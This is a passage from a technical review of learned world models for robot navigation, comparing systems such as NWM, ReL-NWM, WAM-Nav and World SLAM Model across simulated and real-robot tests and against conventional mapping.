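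In three simulated Habitat apartments, averaging 52 square metres, the robot covered more of the floor than C-BET, an earlier exploration method. In a real room of two by four metres, it covered more than 80% of the floor in 140,000 steps, which is about 23 hours of driving at the reported pace of 500 steps in about five minutes. In a second run, it reached the far end of the room only after 250,000 steps.

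The results were much worse in a real space of 10 by 23 metres with shelves, tables and chairs. After 600,000 steps, or about 100 hours at the same pace, the robot had covered 60% of it. One reason was that the battery forced the robot to return to its charger about every ten minutes, so it explored the area around the charger far more than the rest. The light also changed, and people moved some of the objects. The model kept predicting a chair or a cardboard box in its old place, so the robot treated a familiar spot as new territory and kept going back. The model trained on all past episodes, including those from before the objects moved, which may have preserved the outdated predictions.

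Some of the robot's behavior was also built in rather than learned. A depth sensor cancelled any forward move that would have caused a collision, and a conventional navigation system drove the robot back to its charger.

### Ranking routes by predicted video

*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes NWM, a video model with a billion parameters trained on recordings from several kinds of robot. NWM takes up to four past frames, a movement and a time gap, and generates the frame the robot would see afterwards. To plan, it uses the cross-entropy method to search for movements whose last predicted frame resembles a photograph of the goal. It can also rank paths proposed by another system, such as NoMaD, a policy that imitates recorded driving and has no world model.

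Navigation World Models compared two-second plans with the path a robot had actually taken in recordings of outdoor driving. The average error was 1.93 for NoMaD alone, 1.78 when NWM picked the best of 32 NoMaD paths, and 1.13 when NWM planned by itself. NWM could also plan under new constraints without retraining, such as having to turn before moving forward, but no robot carried out any of these plans.

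Other researchers have since tested NWM in simulators where the agent carries out its plans. *Efficient Image-Goal Navigation with Representative Latent World Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached 20% of its goals in Gibson buildings. *WAM-Nav* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.1% in cluttered rooms, homes and shops. Both groups were promoting rival models, and Yang and colleagues used NWM's original weights without adapting them to the simulator. Still, accurate two-second plans on outdoor recordings evidently don't guarantee that a robot will reach its goal.

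Zhang and colleagues' own model, ReL-NWM, predicts features from the pretrained DINOv3 encoder without generating an image. LS-NWM, an earlier model, predicts a compressed version of the image. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results in Gibson, where an agent had to stop within two metres of the goal.

| | Success (%) | SPL (%) | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM | 20 | 20.0 | 55.3 |
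| LS-NWM | 55 | 30.9 | 5.2 |
| ReL-NWM | 60 | 48.5 | 1.5 |

ReL-NWM succeeded only slightly more often than LS-NWM, but its successful trips were much more direct, with an average efficiency of 0.81 compared with 0.56. NWM's few successes followed the shortest path almost exactly, which suggests that it reached only the easy goals. SPL doesn't measure computing time, which for a trip that needed 40 plans would be 37 minutes with NWM and one minute with ReL-NWM.

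Zhang and colleagues also ran ReL-NWM on a Unitree G1 humanoid with one camera and an onboard computer. The robot had to walk down a long office corridor and turn at a junction, while a conventional controller handled obstacles. It reached its destination in six of nine trials.

Video prediction remains difficult in unfamiliar buildings. Bar and colleagues report that NWM's predicted frames slowly drift towards scenes from its training data in new surroundings. Adding unlabelled video from head-mounted cameras lowered the prediction error in an unfamiliar place from 0.658 to 0.652, but raised it in a familiar one from 0.295 to 0.368.

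### Scoring movements against a goal

*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, August 2026) argues that a navigation model needs to predict only whether a series of movements leads towards the goal. Its Latent World Model predicts features of the state after each movement, and a second network scores how compatible those features are with an image of the goal.

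A recording shows the result of only one series of movements, so the researchers borrow others from elsewhere in the data. If a borrowed series would end d metres from where the goal image was taken, the model learns to give it a score of about −ln d. A series that ends 10 centimetres away scores 2.3, one that ends a metre away scores 0, and one that ends four metres away scores −1.4. When trained with 16 series to compare for each image, the model picked the true series out of five 59% of the time on one set of recordings. When trained without borrowed series, it did so 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

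These scores depend only on straight-line distance, so a series of movements that goes through a wall scores the same as one that goes around it. This rarely matters on an open campus but could matter at every doorway in a building.

The table shows how often each model picked the true series out of five on three sets of recordings. RECON comes from open outdoor areas, SCAND from a university campus, and the researchers' own set from a campus, a residential area and a park.

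| | RECON (%) | SCAND (%) | Own set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM | 27.2 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| DINO-WM | 73.9 | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| Latent World Model | 87.5 | 39.4 | 46.4 |
| The same, given the goal image before it predicts | 88.1 | 71.0 | 83.8 |

On the last two sets, most of the advantage came from giving the model the goal in advance. This makes it more like a value function for one goal at a time than a general predictor of the surroundings.

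The researchers then used the model to train a policy. For pairs of frames from video without recorded actions, the model chose the best of 64 standard movement sequences, and the policy learned to imitate the choice. Next, the policy proposed its own sequences and learned by reinforcement from the model's scores, without further driving. On a physical robot in six scenarios, it reached the goal 66.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for both NoMaD and a simpler imitation policy. If each scenario was tried once, the difference is two trials. Indoors, Wang and colleagues show the robot reaching one goal from different starting points but give no success rate. They also warn that the method relies on nearby places having similar features, which can fail in cluttered places because a small movement can change the view abruptly.

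### Joining prediction with action or mapping

WAM-Nav is a world-action model, in which one network generates the robot's next 24 movements together with a compressed version of a single future image. It was trained on more than 400 hours of simulated trips through scanned and synthetic buildings. Its inputs are recent colour and depth images, the robot's recent movements, and a goal, which can be a photograph or a position.

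The main baseline was NavDP, a policy trained in simulation that generates paths without predicting images. In 6,000 simulated episodes, WAM-Nav reached 50.2% of photographed goals, compared with 43.4% for NavDP. Its SPL (success weighted by path length) was 48.2%, compared with 41.4%. When the goal was a position, the success rates were closer, at 80.4% for WAM-Nav and 77.8% for NavDP.

Yang and colleagues also trained the network with and without the image prediction, the comparison missing from the robot studies in the previous section. Prediction raised success on photographed goals from 43.9% to 50.2%. Predicting further ahead lowered success to 46.2% with four future images, 39.6% with eight and 30.4% with 24, so with eight or more the policy did worse than with no prediction. The researchers attribute the decline to errors that accumulate when the viewpoint changes a lot, which happens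 more in walking than in moving an arm.

On a real G1 humanoid, WAM-Nav succeeded in 85% of 40 trials across a meeting room, a warehouse, a lobby and a parking lot. Some failures came from obstacles near the robot's feet that the camera couldn't see. In others, the planned path had room for the camera but not for the robot's body.

*World SLAM Model* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) adds mapping. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it. The system starts from a pretrained video generator and trains on simulated trips. Given colour images and the goal's position, it generates the next frames of a trip towards the goal. Another part of the network estimates the depth and camera position in each frame, and the robot follows the estimated positions. After a few movements, the system takes in the real images, corrects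 its recent estimates and plans again.

It succeeded in 70.3% of episodes in simulated homes and 73.9% in commercial buildings. The best baseline, LoGoPlanner, also had a depth camera and scored 59.6% and 65.8%. Three older methods have identical scores in this paper and in Yang and colleagues' paper, so the two groups seem to have used the same benchmark. WAM-Nav scored 61.4% in homes and 77.4% in commercial buildings on that benchmark.

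Qin and colleagues trained a version that generates future frames but doesn't estimate its position or map what it has already seen. Its success rate was about 36 percentage points lower in both kinds of building. The robot gets its goal as a position relative to its starting point, so a system that loses track of its own position no longer knows where the goal is. The researchers don't report a version that maps without generating future frames, so it is unknown how much prediction contributes. Like the *Minecraft* agent Mirror, World SLAM Model and WAM-Nav can't compare candidate actions because they don't take them as input.

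### What happens outside the simulator

| System | Training data | Input when navigating | Simulated result | Real-robot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathdreamer | paths through scanned buildings | panoramas, graph of reachable points | 50.4% success | none |
| Curiosity with an RSSM | its own exploration | one small camera image | covered more than C-BET | 80% of 8 m², 60% of 230 m² |
| NWM | recordings from several robots | colour images | 8% to 20% success, in rivals' tests | none |
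| ReL-NWM | robot recordings | colour images | 60% success | 6 of 9 trials |
| Latent World Model | outdoor recordings | colour images | none | 66.7% over six scenarios |
| WAM-Nav | simulated trips | colour and depth images | 43% to 65% success, same humanoid | 85% of 40 trials |
| World SLAM Model | simulated trips | colour images | 70% to 74% success | none |

Apart from the exploring robot, the systems tested both in simulation and in reality scored higher in reality. These scores don't show that the systems transferred without loss, because the real and simulated tests differed. ReL-NWM's real task was a single corridor with one turn, while its simulated buildings were whole homes and offices. The places where WAM-Nav walked had not been filled with obstacles to make a benchmark difficult. ReL-NWM's real-world result also comes from only nine trials, so its true success rate could be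 anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

To measure the loss in performance from simulation to real buildings, researchers have to test the same methods on the same task in both. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* does this for three methods without a world model. The robot had to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, in 20 simulated homes and six real ones.

| Method | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) |
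|---|---|---|
| Conventional mapping and path planning | 78 | 80 |
| Mapping and planning with some learned parts | 81 | 90 |
| One network from images to actions | 77 | 23 |

The three methods performed about equally in simulation, but the single network dropped 54 points in real homes. This is plausibly because a map of free and blocked floor looks much the same in a simulator and in a house, whereas camera images differ. Switching simulators can hurt performance just as much. DD-PPO, a policy trained on billions of frames in Habitat, reached 1.4% of its goals in Yang and colleagues' tests, which used a different simulator and robot.

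### Learned models against maps

A conventional system measures distances with a laser or depth camera, estimates the robot's position, and marks each small square of floor as free or blocked. It then searches the map for the shortest route. To explore, it can send the robot to the edge of the mapped area. The system needs no training, and its map covers every room the robot has visited.

None of the studies described here compares a learned world model with such a system in the same real building. The 80% and 90% success rates in real homes are at least as good as most of the real-robot results for world models, and they come from more trials. But the tasks were different, and finding any chair may be easier or harder than finding the spot where somebody took a photograph. Several of the learned systems also rely on conventional components. The exploring TurtleBot needed them to get home,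 and ReL-NWM needed them to avoid obstacles.

World models compare more favourably with policies that lack one. World SLAM Model beat LoGoPlanner, the Latent World Model's policy beat NoMaD, and WAM-Nav beat a version of itself without prediction. NWM can also accept new constraints, such as a ban on left turns. This is an advantage over a trained policy but not over a map, since a path search can apply such constraints just as easily.

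A learned model could improve on a map mainly by predicting what the map doesn't contain. A map leaves the space behind a closed door blank, while Pathdreamer can fill it with a likely kitchen, and its test shows that such guesses have some use. A model could also predict where a person in the corridor will be in two seconds, though Bar and colleagues found that NWM had difficulty with such predictions.

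### Long memories and buildings that change

Searching a building takes minutes, and most of these models keep a much shorter history. NWM uses at most four past frames. WAM-Nav uses eight, and when Yang and colleagues doubled this to 16, success at reaching goals shown in photographs fell from 50.2% to 44.9%, apparently because the policy reacted more slowly to sudden changes. World SLAM Model keeps up to 128 compressed steps of four images each, but it stores them in full, so memory and computation grow as the robot sees more, whereas a floor map grows only when the robot enters a new area.

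A long memory can also preserve outdated information. Pathdreamer's point cloud keeps known surfaces in place, which works for a static scan but not when somebody has moved a chair. The TurtleBot's model had the same fault, even though it used no map. A conventional map also goes out of date, and stays that way until the robot returns and measures again.

A good model of a changing building would predict how quickly its own information becomes unreliable. Suppose the robot from the first section has seen the dining-room door open, and the door is open 60% of the time in the long run. If the effect of the sighting fades exponentially over a time scale of two hours, the probability that the door is still open after t hours is

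p(t) = 0.6 + 0.4e^(−t/2).

The short route to the kitchen is better only when this probability is above 0.75, which it is for just under two hours. A robot that remembers only the last few seconds can't use the sighting, and one that treats its map as permanent will still take the short route the next morning. An RSSM could in principle learn such a rule from experience, because its prior can become less certain as time passes. To learn it, the robot would need recordings of the same door over many hours. The simulated benchmarks above don't test for this, because their episodes last only minutes.
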